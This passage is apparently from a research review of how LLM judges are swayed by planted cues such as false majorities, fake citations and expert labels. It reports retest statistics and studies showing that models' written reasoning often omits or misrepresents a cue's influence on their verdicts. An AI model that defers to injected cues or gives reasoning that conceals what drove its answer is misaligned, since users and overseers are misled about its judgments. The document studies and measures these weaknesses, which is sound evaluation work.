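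Some of the numbers are also unreliable. R1-70b's accuracy in maths without any cue is 37% in the majority experiment and 57% in the authority experiment. With the false authority it is 38%, which is 19 points below the second baseline but one point above the first. In the majority experiment, each reasoning model has the same three figures for history as for psychology, which looks like a copying error. The losses of 30 points or more on preference pairs are too large for such problems to explain, but ten-point differences between individual models could easily be noise.

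The most puzzling result is that GPT-4o's accuracy on Emerton-DPO rose from 66% to 80% when a false authority backed the wrong answer. The paper suggests that a citation may prompt the model to check the claim more thoroughly. Another possibility is that the model marks an answer down for carrying the citation. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it put the citation only on wrong answers, where both predict a gain. If the citation were on the better answer, thorough checking should still raise accuracy, while marking down should lower it.

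### The design of the October 2026 retest

Lukassen and colleagues put citations on both answers. They reran nine of CALM's twelve tests on fifteen judges, using the original judging prompt. Seven of the judges write text: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which CALM had also used, and five models from 2026. The other eight are typed decision models, and their verdict is the answer they give the higher probability.

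The majority test adds a sentence after the two answers claiming that most people prefer the worse one. It uses all 439 preference pairs and the same four percentages as CALM, which makes 1,756 prompts per judge. The citation test uses 150 pairs and adds an invented book, web address or quotation to each answer in turn. This makes 450 prompts with a citation on the worse answer and 450 with one on the better answer. Lukassen and colleagues regenerated all the citations because of the mix-up in CALM's data.

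The retest also includes two controls. One is CALM's remark about food, which the retest applies to each assistant in turn, and the other is a new note stating that an assistant identifies as a software engineer. These controls show how many verdicts change when a judge reads any additional sentence about one of the assistants.

Every judge received each clean prompt twice and each prompt with a cue once. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it. GPT-6.1 Sol and the two Claude models accept no temperature setting, so they ran at their defaults. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash had to use hidden reasoning, which the researchers set to low effort.

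### Separating the cue from chance

Repeating prompts without a cue matters most for inconsistent judges. With a claimed majority, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 12 of 100 verdicts and Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 10. Without any cue, Haiku changed about 9 and Sonnet about 4, so the excess over chance is only 3 for Haiku and 6 for Sonnet.

An excess can arise by chance, so Lukassen and colleagues use a permutation test. Suppose a judge first picks A, picks A again when the clean prompt is repeated, and then picks A, B, B and B with the four claimed majorities. Three of the four cue prompts changed the verdict and the repeat did not, so this question contributes 3/4 − 0 = 0.75 to the excess. If the cue has no effect, a prompt with the cue is just another repeat of the clean prompt, so any of the five later verdicts could equally well have been the repeat. The contribution would be 0.75 if the repeat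 were one of the two As and 2/4 − 1 = −0.5 if it were one of the three Bs, for an average of (2 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.5)/5 = 0.

The test draws the repeat at random for every question and adds up the excess, and it does this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these rounds in which the total excess is at least as large, in either direction, as the real one. A correction for the number of tests keeps the expected share of false discoveries at 5%.

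Statistical significance alone was a poor criterion. Among the typed decision models, 81 of 88 combinations of model and test had a significant excess. When a judge almost never changes its verdict by chance, a handful of changed verdicts is enough to produce one. The researchers therefore also require the 95% interval to lie above 5 points, and if the interval includes 5, the result is unclear. The threshold is a judgment call, and they also report how many judges exceed 2 and 10 points.

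### Claimed majorities

The next table gives each judge's excess with its 95% interval. The third column gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of verdicts for the majority's answer. This is also the loss in accuracy, because the claimed majority always preferred the worse answer. The last column gives the excess for the remark about food.

| Judge | Excess, majority | Move towards the majority's answer | Excess, food remark |
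|---|---|---|---|
| *Text-writing, 2024* | | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 (11 to 18) | +17 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 3 (1 to 5) | 0 | 5 |
| *Text-writing, 2026* | | | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 (0 to 2) | +1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 (4 to 9) | +8 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 (4 to 7) | +7 | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 (3 to 9) | +9 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 (1 to 6) | +5 | 4 |
| *Typed decision models* | | | |
| Jev 1.13 | 20 (16 to 24) | +22 | 5 |
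| Kev 4B | 19 (16 to 22) | +18 | 6 |
| Tev1 4B | 4 (3 to 6) | +4 | 5 |
| Solar Decide | 3 (0 to 6) | +6 | 2 |
| D1 | 7 (5 to 9) | +5 | 3 |
| Perplexity Decider | 26 (22 to 30) | +26 | 2 |
| Clef | 27 (23 to 31) | +27 | 1 |
| Clef Flash | 12 (9 to 15) | +12 | 4 |

By the 5-point rule, a claimed majority biases GPT-3.5 Turbo and five of the typed decision models, but none of the five 2026 models that write text. Four of those 2026 models still have a statistically significant excess, and their intervals include 5, so they may or may not exceed the threshold. Only GPT-6.1 Sol has an interval entirely below 5.

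The direction of the changes suggests that some of them do. About 10 of 100 verdicts by Sonnet changed, and the net move towards the majority's answer was 8, so roughly 9 verdicts went towards it and 1 away from it. Sonnet, Gemini and Qwen each lost between 7 and 9 points of accuracy to a sentence that contains no information about the answers. (The paper gives no intervals for these moves.)

For several judges the net move is larger than the excess. The reason is that the excess hardly registers what a cue does to close calls. Suppose a judge picks the worse answer to some question with probability $p$ on the clean prompt and with a higher probability $q$ when a majority supports it, and suppose its verdicts are independent draws. Two clean verdicts differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and a clean verdict differs from one with the cue with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. The excess on this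 question is the difference,

$$E = p(1-q) + q(1-p) - 2p(1-p) = (q-p)(1-2p),$$

while the net move is simply $q-p$. If the judge was undecided, with $p = 0.5$, the excess is zero even if the majority raises $q$ to 0.9. The net move is 0.4 in this case. When the cue always supports the same answer, as here, the net move is therefore the better estimate of its effect. The excess remains useful for cues that push different verdicts in different directions, since these cancel out in the net move.

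Comparing the claimed majority with the food remark helps show whether the sentence's content matters. For Sonnet and Qwen, the claimed majority changed clearly more verdicts beyond chance than the food remark did. For Gemini it did not, with an excess of 5 for the majority and 7 for the food remark. Gemini is the only 2026 text-writing judge that the food remark biases under the 5-point rule. GPT-4o's few changes under a claimed majority went equally in both directions, which looks like a reaction to an extra sentence rather than deference.

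Larger majorities affect most judges slightly more. When the fake majority grows from 60% to 90%, the median robustness rate falls from 93% to 89% for the 2026 text-writing judges, from 87% to 80% for the typed decision models, and from 86% to 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ye and colleagues saw no significant difference, perhaps because they had about a third as many pairs.

### How much has improved since 2024

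Much of the large apparent improvement from CALM's published figures to the 2026 judges must come from differences between the tests, because models included in both studies improved too. GPT-4o's excess under a claimed majority fell from about 13 in CALM to 3 in the retest. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which CALM calls ChatGPT, it fell from about 22 to 15.

Several differences in method could explain why the retest's results differed from CALM's, but the two studies don't show which of them did. CALM ran its judges at a temperature of 0.7, while the retest ran these two at zero. The retest also shuffled the order of the answers, and it used all 439 pairs because nobody outside the original team can tell which 150 CALM used.

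In the retest, the five 2026 text-writing judges have a median excess of 5, slightly higher than GPT-4o's 3. The evidence of progress on claimed majorities since 2024 therefore comes from the comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker of the two older models. The retest did not include the open models that lost 28 to 37 points to a false majority in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, so it is unclear whether they would also have done better under its conditions.

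### Why typed decision models follow majorities

Typed decision models are more susceptible to claimed majorities than most text-writing judges, and this seems to be partly because of how they are made. Perplexity and Cloudflare built Perplexity Decider and Clef from Qwen3.8-27B, which is also one of the text-writing judges. Qwen's excess is 6, while the two models built from it have excesses of 26 and 27.

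The descendants differ from Qwen in their additional training, the form of the request, and giving a verdict without first writing an explanation. Lukassen and colleagues say they cannot tell from their design which of these matters, but another of their experiments suggests that the form of the request matters for Clef. The majority claim changed 27 of 100 verdicts when it was in one text with the question and answers, 7 when the same words were in separate labelled fields, and 4 when there was a separate question for each criterion, such as accuracy or depth. Clef may treat the majority claim as part of the material when everything is in one block, and as a side remark when the claim has its own label.

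The same steps reduced Perplexity Decider's changes only from 26 to about 20, left Jev's almost the same, and raised Tev1's from 4 to 9 and then to 12, so they aren't a general remedy.

A fake majority or citation can also shift a model's probabilities without changing its verdict. A claimed majority raised the probability of the answer it favoured by 0.10 on average in the median typed decision model and by 0.26 in Clef. Resending a clean prompt moved the median model's probabilities by only 0.003. With either a claimed majority or a fake citation, the median model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of the prompts.

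Most of the verdicts that changed were close calls. Across all tests except emotional tone and citations on the better answer, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. The majority test uses preference pairs, many of which are close calls. Even without a cue, the 2026 text-writing judges agree with the dataset's label in only 72 to 80% of cases, and some of the rejected answers may be as good as the preferred ones. The same sentence would probably change fewer verdicts on pairs with a clear difference in quality.

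### Fake citations repel most judges

Fake citations affect the 2026 text-writing judges much more than claimed majorities do. The table gives the excess and the accuracy when the citation is attached to each of the two answers in turn. A negative cue effect means the judge moves away from the cited answer.

| Judge | Excess, on worse | Excess, on better | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, on worse | Accuracy, on better | Cue effect |
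|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Text-writing, 2024* | | | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13 | 7 | 59% | 47% | 65% | +18 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 14 | 62% | 75% | 48% | −27 |
| *Text-writing, 2026* | | | | | | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 29 | 59% | 94% | 27% | −67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 31 | 71% | 90% | 35% | −55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9 | 35 | 74% | 87% | 35% | −52 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12 | 29 | 67% | 89% | 30% | −59 |
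| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12 | 26 | 67% | 88% | 31% | −57 |
| *Typed decision models* | | | | | | |
| Jev 1.13 | 12 | 29 | 72% | 85% | 42% | −43 |
| Kev 4B | 15 | 22 | 63% | 75% | 42% | −33 |
| Tev1 4B | 15 | 23 | 60% | 77% | 34% | −43 |
| Solar Decide | 8 | 12 | 61% | 71% | 45% | −26 |
| D1 | 18 | 30 | 70% | 89% | 40% | −49 |
| Perplexity Decider | 16 | 38 | 71% | 87% | 33% | −54 |
| Clef | 17 | 34 | 71% | 88% | 37% | −51 |
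| Clef Flash | 12 | 8 | 61% | 66% | 57% | −9 |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo favors answers with fake citations. Every other judge is less likely to pick an answer when a fake citation is added to it, whether that answer is the better or the worse one. GPT-6.1 Sol agrees with the dataset's label on 59% of pairs without fake citations, 94% when the worse answer has one, and 27% when the better answer does. A judge that always picked the answer without a citation would score 100% and 0% in the last two cases, which is fairly close to GPT-6.1 Sol's results.

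Marking down the cited answer explains the gains in accuracy in both studies. If citations had made GPT-4o check the answers more thoroughly, its accuracy should not have fallen from 62% to 48% when the citation was on the better answer. When the citation was on the worse answer, its accuracy rose from 62% to 75%, similar to the rise from 66% to 80% in the earlier study. The retest takes its pairs from the same four preference datasets as that study, plus one more.

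For most of the 2026 judges, the penalty for citations produces a much larger excess on better answers than on worse ones, mostly because more verdicts can change, as with the invented judges in the first section. By the 5-point rule, all five are biased when the citation is on the better answer, but only GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet and Haiku are when it is on the worse one. A penalty for the better answer can only spoil right verdicts, and a penalty for the worse answer can only correct wrong ones, which are fewer. Gemini was wrong on 26% of the clean pairs and gained 13 points when the citation was on the worse answer, half of what it could have gained. It was right on 74% and lost 39 points when the citation was on the better answer, about half of what it could have lost. As a share of the verdicts that could change, the other four judges react somewhat more strongly when the citation is on the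 worse answer.

### Is it wrong to reject a fake citation?

Whether this counts as a bias depends on why the judges reject the citations. One test question asks for the last step in the life of a young bird, and the answer is leaving the nest. GPT-4-Turbo added a quotation in which Nelson Mandela, interviewed in 1994, praises this answer as a metaphor for independence. A careful human judge would also mark the answer down for that quotation. The dataset's label applies to the answer without the quotation, so a judge that sensibly penalizes a fabricated source loses accuracy.

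Several findings fit this charitable reading. Quotations changed the most verdicts and web addresses generally the fewest, and an invented remark by a famous person is easier to recognise as absurd than an ordinary web address. The judges also tend to reject the same citations. When a citation on the better answer made one 2026 text-writing judge change its verdict, another changed its verdict on the same prompt in 60% of cases, compared with 23% when the first had kept its verdict. With a claimed majority instead of a citation, the figures were only 16% and 9%.

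But the judges may also penalize any superfluous text. When GPT-4-Turbo padded the better answer with redundant phrases, the five 2026 judges changed between 10 and 19 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, again shifting away from the altered answer. They could penalize a citation that adds nothing to an answer for the same reason. The retest did not control for this, for example by adding an equally long but harmless parenthesis.

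Lukassen and colleagues point out that only tests with real citations could show whether the judges are wrong to reject answers that cite sources. If a judge rejects answers with real, relevant citations as often as answers with fake ones, it penalizes them for documenting their claims, and using it as a reward in training would teach a model to leave its sources out. If it rejects only the answers with fake citations, it is judging correctly. The existing data fit either possibility.

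The results also provide little evidence about claimed experts, because the retest does not include notes such as "Field experts recommend option B". Such a note comes from outside the answer, like a claimed majority, whereas a citation is part of the answer and is the responsibility of whoever wrote it. The retest also does not test citations or majorities on questions with one definite answer. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, a false authority reduced all five models' accuracy on such questions, by between 7 and 22 points on average. The judges seem to have moved towards the authority, perhaps because a bare exam option gives them little other information. It is an open question whether 2026 judges still do this.

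### What a single fixed sentence can miss

The majority test uses one sentence, changing only the percentage and the assistant's letter. The sentence is blunt and is only there to influence the verdict. It has also been public since 2024, as have the pairs. Lukassen and colleagues warn that the newer models may have seen some of the pairs in training. The models could have seen the sentence too. A judge could therefore have learned to ignore this wording without becoming less swayed by popularity in general.

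In practice, signs of popularity rarely look like the sentence about 90% of people. A judge may see the number of votes below a forum post, a star rating, three earlier reviewers who agree with each other, or an answer that begins with "as most doctors now accept". These cues are ordinary parts of the input and may sometimes be informative. Lukassen and colleagues found that their identity notes changed no more verdicts than the note about a software engineer. They caution that this doesn't show that the models treat the groups fairly, because identity normally shows through names, dialect or topic. Similarly, a judge that ignores the sentence about 90% of people may still be swayed by more typical signs of popularity.

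Some evidence suggests that judges react more strongly to cues that are part of the answer itself. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered the median accuracy of the 2026 text-writing judges from 97% to 30%, although the prompt tells them to be as objective as possible. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, inserting "wait, let me think about it" between two options made reasoning models more likely to choose the later one, even though the phrase gives no reason to prefer it.

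In the retest, the claimed majority also always favors the worse answer, so the results show how much a false majority lowers accuracy, but not whether a judge would follow a correct majority equally often.

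## What judges' written reasoning reveals about the cue

A judge's explanation doesn't reliably show whether a cue changed its verdict. Judges that give a verdict first and then justify it tend not to mention the cue. Judges that reason at length first often mention it, but that doesn't show whether they followed it. Reading explanations is therefore not a reliable substitute for the tests in the previous section, which find biased verdicts by sending each question twice.

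### Justifications that leave out the label

Marioriyad, Rohban and Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, attached labels to texts and checked whether the judges mentioned them. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash each compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of long explanations by Reddit users, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. After the two texts, the prompt named a source for each, for example a human expert for the first and an unknown source for the second. In other runs, it dated one text 2025 and the other 1950. Humans wrote all the texts, including those labeled "LLM".

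The researchers then swapped the labels and ran the same pairs again. Their *verdict shift rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the first text before the swap, minus the share after it. For example, GPT-4o picked the first ELI5 answer in 62% of pairs when that answer had the expert label and the other had the unknown label, and in 44% after the swap, a shift of 18 points. Like the cue effect, the rate is a net figure.

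| Favoured label, compared with | GPT-4o, ELI5 | Gemini, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, with Old | +30 | +16 | +16 | +4 |
| Expert, with Unknown | +18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human, with Unknown | +7 | +3 | +14 | +6 |
| Human, with LLM | +4 | +6 | +16 | +22 |
| LLM, with Unknown | +4 | +5 | +4 | +5 |

The paper ranks the sources as Expert, Human, LLM and Unknown, from most to least favoured. No judge compared an expert's answer directly with an ordinary human's, so the paper places Expert above Human because GPT-4o shifted by 18 points for experts and only 7 for humans. Some of the smaller shifts could also be due to chance. A 4-point shift could come from just four pairs, and four changes would all go the same way by chance one time in eight.

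The net figure also hides a shift toward the second story. Gemini picked the first story in 85% of pairs when the labels were Human and Unknown, and in 79% when those labels were swapped. When LLM replaced Human, the figures fell to 58% and 53%. A preference for human authors can't explain why changing that one label moved about a quarter of the verdicts to the second story, whichever story carried the label.

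None of the justifications mentioned a label. The judges instead praised qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. On at least 18 of the ELI5 pairs, GPT-4o chose whichever answer had the expert label, so it explained why one answer was better and then why the other was, although only the labels had changed.

However, the format made this omission likely. The prompt requires the number of the better response first, then a brief reason. Because language models generate text in order, the judge wrote its verdict before its justification, so the justification can't have caused the verdict. The instruction to consider correctness and clarity also doesn't encourage the judge to mention authorship. CALM's prompt puts the explanation before the verdict, an order that *The Silent Judge* did not test.

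### Traces from three versions of a model

Wang and colleagues examined the reasoning that comes before the verdict. They compared untrained models with versions trained by SFT and by their own method, Epistemic Independence Training (EIT), which uses reinforcement learning on data where the cue is right half the time. For each method, they randomly sampled 50 reasoning traces and counted how many had each of four features.

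| Feature of the trace | Untrained | SFT | EIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses relevant knowledge of the subject | 34% | 12% | 87% |
| Carries out a calculation, derivation or logical step | 45% | 12% | 91% |
| Rejects the cue and gives a reason | 8% | 5% | 78% |
| Uses the language of independence | 15% | 89% | 72% |

Wang and colleagues call the SFT pattern "performative independence" because the model has learned phrases about thinking for itself but does little independent reasoning. They suggest this happens because SFT rewards a model for matching the wording of example responses, whether or not its answer is correct. They present this as an interpretation, since SFT and EIT differ in several other ways.

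Their main example asks how the clocks on a fast-moving spaceship appear to observers on Earth. Option A, the correct one, is that they run slower. Option B is that they run faster, and a note beside it claims that authoritative analysis recommends it. The three versions respond as follows:

- The untrained model recalls time dilation and concludes that A is correct. It then comes to the note, wonders whether the analysis accounts for something it has missed, and answers B.
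- The SFT model writes that it should not let external authority influence its judgment. It does no physics and answers B.
- The EIT model writes down the formula $t' = t/\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}$, where $t$ is the time that passes on the ship's clock and $t'$ the time that passes on Earth. At 60% of the speed of light, for instance, one hour on the ship takes 1.25 hours on Earth, so the ship's clock looks slow. The trace then points out that the recommendation contradicts the physics, and the answer is A.

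### Problems with the trace analysis

The difference between 12% and 91% is too large to be sampling noise, but the paper gives little information about how the counting worked. It doesn't say who or what coded the traces, whether the coder knew which method had produced each one, or how often two coders agreed. Blinding would have been difficult anyway, because the SFT model's stock phrases give it away. The sample size is also unclear. With exactly 50 traces every percentage would be even, and the table includes 45%, 89% and 91%. (The text elsewhere mentions "50+" traces.)

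The disagreement rate also depends on how many of the cues were wrong. If half had backed the correct answer, a model that is usually right would have had reason to disagree with only about half of them. A rate of 78% therefore suggests that most of the sampled cues were wrong, or that the coding was generous.

Wang and colleagues chose eight case studies for the appendix in which the other versions fail and EIT succeeds, so the cases can't show how often that happens. In three of them, the claimed majority backs the correct answer, so deference to the majority didn't cause the errors. In one of these three, the claimed majority is 62 people who favour the right concentration of acid in a wine, and both the untrained model and the SFT model pick the wrong one.

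The SFT traces in these case studies follow one of two scripts. In the three with an authority cue, the model writes that the recommendation agrees with its own analysis, and follows it. In the three with a majority cue, the model writes that popular opinion should not influence it, and picks the other answer. All six answers are wrong, and none of the traces contains any actual analysis. This fits the idea that SFT taught the model phrases, although only the majority-cue traces use the language of independence.

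The appendix has another version of the spaceship question, which asks whether the clocks appear slow from Earth or from the moon. Both answers are correct, since the ship moves fast relative to both. In the EIT trace, the model rejects the moon because it is far away and "not part of the same frame of reference", which is incorrect physics. The trace would still count as using subject knowledge, because the features measure whether a model reasons about the subject, whether or not the reasoning is correct.

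### Whether the reasoning causes the verdict

Wang and colleagues conclude that a cue overrides correct reasoning in untrained models rather than preventing it. They report that in most failures the model had derived the correct answer before it encountered the cue. But the model reads the whole prompt, including the cue, before it writes anything, so the cue can influence the trace from the start. None of the four features measures how often a model reaches the right answer and then abandons it, and only 34% of the untrained models' traces use relevant knowledge.

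The SFT results also suggest that a judge's written reasoning doesn't always show how it reached its verdict. The paper doesn't specify which model produced the traces. If it was Qwen3-4B, the SFT version chose the correct one of two options on about 80% of test questions even when a false majority backed the other one, but it wrote out a logical step in only 12% of traces. In that case, it must have worked out many of its answers without writing out the reasoning.

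Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested causation directly by exchanging one prompt's reasoning for another's. Their cue was a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor thinks a certain answer is right. Let $x$ be the clean prompt and $x_h$ the prompt with the professor, let $c$ and $c_h$ be the reasoning that the model writes for each, and let $p$ be the probability it then gives to the professor's answer. The two effects are

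$$\text{Direct} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\big], \qquad \text{Indirect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\big].$$

The direct effect is the change in the probability of the professor's answer when the professor is added to the prompt but the original reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the professor is left out but the reasoning is replaced with what the model wrote when the prompt mentioned him. Suppose the probability is 0.20 on the clean prompt, 0.35 with only the professor added, and 0.45 with only the reasoning replaced. The direct effect is then 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.25.

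Zaman and Srivastava applied this to reasoning that did not mention the professor. The indirect effect differed from zero for each of three small models on each of three question sets. It was smaller than the direct effect for Gemma 3 4B on two of the sets and larger for Llama 3 8B on two. Reasoning that never mentions the professor can therefore still carry his influence, either by supporting his answer or by weakening the alternatives.

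They argue that leaving out a cue doesn't prove that the reasoning is unrelated to the verdict, and their results support this. But this makes the cue harder to detect, because its influence can look like an ordinary argument about the question. Some responses counted as leaving out the cue may also have named the professor, since the language model that checked for mentions found only 31% of them.

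They also suggest that many omissions are just incomplete reporting, because a model often mentions the professor given enough attempts. With 16 responses per question, Gemma produced at least one mention nearly 90% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since a model that mentions the professor in only 13% of its responses would have an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16.

### Reasoning models and the professor's opinion

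The largest test of an expert cue here comes from Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*. Twelve open-weight reasoning models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a cue and then with a claim that a Stanford professor, an expert in the subject, believed a certain wrong answer. The models switched to the professor's answer on 2,034 of 5,976 prompts, or 34%. (Some of these switches may be chance, because Young did not repeat the clean prompts.)

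The measured rate at which judges' reasoning acknowledged the professor's influence depends almost entirely on the coder. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), a keyword search backed by three language models found an acknowledgment in 97.3% of 2,034 cases, while Claude Sonnet 4 found one in 53.9%. Only the keyword method counted an acknowledgment in 883 cases, and only Claude did in 2. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06. There are no human labels to show which coder is more accurate.

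In a typical disputed trace, the model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. The keyword search counts this trace because it names the professor, but Claude doesn't because the trace presents the professor's opinion as incidental. The same model had given a different answer without the professor, so its claim to have reached B independently is doubtful. The trace closely resembles the first script in the SFT traces, so the pattern isn't limited to models trained on examples of independence.

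Claude's figures also suggest that models report an expert's influence less often than some other influences. Claude found an acknowledgment in 79.4% of cases when the hint claimed to come from unauthorized access to the answer key, compared with 53.9% for the professor and a low of 35.5% for a hint about the model's own earlier answer. Young also cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which found acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit or because the studies coded responses differently.

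Someone who reads only a model's final answer will miss most mentions of the hint. Across all types of hint, a keyword search found mentions in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this suppression, which may be too strong, since a short final answer has little room for a mention.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) seems to show the opposite, but it measures whether a model's reasoning supports its answer, not whether the reasoning mentions the user's pressure. In its tests of models that handle both images and text, the reasoning and the answer nearly always matched, either both agreeing with the user or both disagreeing. The average gap was 1.39% in single-turn conversations and 0.77% in longer ones. If a model invents an argument for the user's mistake and then repeats the mistake in its answer,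 the two count as consistent.

### What a reader can detect

A judge's written admission that it deferred to a cue is useful evidence, especially when its verdict without the cue is also available. One of Wang and colleagues' case studies asks for the energy released when polonium-210 decays. The untrained model answered correctly without a cue. When the prompt attributed a wrong value to "authoritative research", the model recalled the right value, wrote that the research would be more reliable than its recollection, and switched. Comparing the two verdicts shows that the answer changed, and the written reasoning gives a plausible reason.

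A mention of the cue is harder to interpret. Young coded only the cases where a model had switched to the hinted answer, so nobody knows how often the models named the professor in the other two thirds of cases. If they did so just as often, a mention wouldn't help predict whether a model had switched. This is a real possibility, since in 78% of the EIT traces the model brings up the cue in order to reject it. A keyword search would flag these traces along with those in which the model defers to the cue.

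A judge's failure to mention the cue is only weak evidence that the cue didn't affect its verdict. GPT-4o's justifications never mentioned the expert label that swayed its verdicts, and a judge's reasoning can favour the professor's answer without mentioning him. Detecting this influence still requires a comparison with the same prompt without the cue.

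## Panels of judges and applied tasks

A panel of judge models can only correct errors that its members don't share. A false majority in the prompt reaches every member, so a panel is usually about as easy to sway as a single judge. Debate among the members makes the verdicts less stable. In applied tasks, such as reviewing code or scientific papers, the cue can be part of the submitted work, and its effect depends strongly on its wording. Adding the comment "correct code" at the top of a program changes many verdicts, but few change when the comment credits an expert.

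### Debates and meta-judges

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of combining judge models. In *multi-agent debate*, one model scores both answers and explains its scores. A critic model, whose prompt encourages it to disagree, then criticises this judgment and gives its own scores. The first model can revise or keep its scores, and its scores after three rounds decide the verdict. In *meta-judging*, two to four models each write a judgment. A meta-judge reads them all, then either selects the best one or writes its own.

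The researchers ran both systems on CALM's 439 preference pairs and on 480 pairs from MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions. They then added a sentence claiming that most people favour one of the answers, and showed it to every model in each system. They report the robustness rate defined earlier, which they call a consistency rate.

The robustness rate averaged 73.2% for the judge alone, 68.8% after one round of debate and 69.1% after three, across nine judge-critic pairings and both datasets. It fell in the first round for every pairing on both datasets. The size of the drop also depended on the critic. On the CALM pairs, the rate for a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fell from 68.9% to 59.2% with DeepSeek-V3 as its critic, but only to 66.5% with Llama 3.3 70B.

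Ma and colleagues' results show that debate makes verdicts change more often, but not necessarily that it amplifies bias, as they conclude. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since a debate has more steps at which chance can affect the verdict, and the verdicts did not necessarily move towards the majority. Verdicts also became less stable in the tests where the researchers swapped the answers, lengthened one of them or asked for reasoning first. Stability fell by 8 to 11 points in these tests, about twice the drop for a claimed majority. Debate may therefore just make judges less consistent in general.

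Under a claimed majority, meta-judging lowered the robustness rate by an average of 2.6 points compared with using the meta-judge's model alone, and debate lowered it by 4.4 points in the first round. The gap between the two methods was much larger for position bias, where debate lowered the rate by 9 points and meta-judging did not lower it, so the paper's conclusion that meta-judges resist bias better applies only weakly to majority claims. Larger pools seemed to reduce the loss when the meta-judge wrote its own verdict, from 2.9 points with two models to 1.1 with four. But the four-model figure comes from only six comparisons, and its interval runs from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 2.4.

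Ma and colleagues tested whether one unbiased member could correct a panel's position bias, using a model modified so that the order of the answers can't affect it. With this model as the critic, GPT-4o-mini kept 83% of its MT-Bench verdicts when the answers were swapped, compared with 79% on its own and 65% with a second GPT-4o-mini as the critic. Adding the unbiased model to a meta-judge's pool made little difference, because meta-judges selected its judgments less often than chance would predict. This may be because it was an older and probably weaker model. The experiment did not include majority claims.

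### Debaters with titles

Developers often give the participants in a debate roles, which can also introduce an authority without any planted sentence. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model discuss which of two texts was better. One copy was a member of the "General Public", and the other had a title such as Judge, Mentor or Expert. Over twelve turns, the researchers measured how often the untitled debater's verdict matched the titled debater's first verdict. With the Expert title, agreement on one of the two datasets rose by the fourth turn from 70% to 76% for GPT-4o and from 83% to 93% for DeepSeek-R1.

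The researchers count any such rise as authority bias. But two debaters without titles would probably also move closer after hearing each other's arguments, and the experiment doesn't include such a pair. Comparing different titles partly avoids this problem. Choi and colleagues report that titles based on expertise or personal respect have more influence than formal ones such as Judge and Foreman. Their figures support this for GPT-4o, whose agreement on that dataset rose by about 8 points with the first two kinds of title and 2 with formal titles. For DeepSeek-R1, agreement rose by 10 to 12 points with all three kinds.

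Choi and colleagues attribute the influence mainly to titled debaters keeping their positions while untitled ones are flexible. If so, a title makes the model that holds it less likely to change its position, which is a different problem from a judge deferring to a label.

### When a majority of judges deserves weight

A real majority of judges can be good evidence. Suppose eleven judges each pick the correct one of two answers 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least six of them are:

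$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{11-k} \approx 0.753.$$

But language models often make the same mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, model this by letting the probability $q$ that a judge is right vary from question to question. On an easy question $q$ may be 0.95, and on a misleading one it may be 0.2. They draw $q$ from a beta distribution with parameters

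$$\alpha = ps, \qquad \beta = (1-p)s, \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1,$$

where $p$ is the average accuracy and $\rho$ is the correlation between two judges' errors. The probability that exactly $k$ of $K$ judges are right is then

$$P(k) = \binom{K}{k}\,\frac{B(\alpha + k,\; \beta + K - k)}{B(\alpha, \beta)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. If $\rho$ is close to 0, $q$ is nearly the same for every question and the judges are independent. If it is close to 1, they are nearly always all right or all wrong together. The table applies this formula to the eleven judges. The last column gives the probability that the majority is right when the vote is nine to two, assuming that either answer was equally likely to be correct beforehand.

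| Error correlation ($\rho$) | Majority right, all votes | Majority right, nine-to-two vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.3% | 94.5% |
| 0.1 | 68.5% | 80.1% |
| 0.3 | 63.4% | 64.5% |
| 0.7 | 60.4% | 53.5% |

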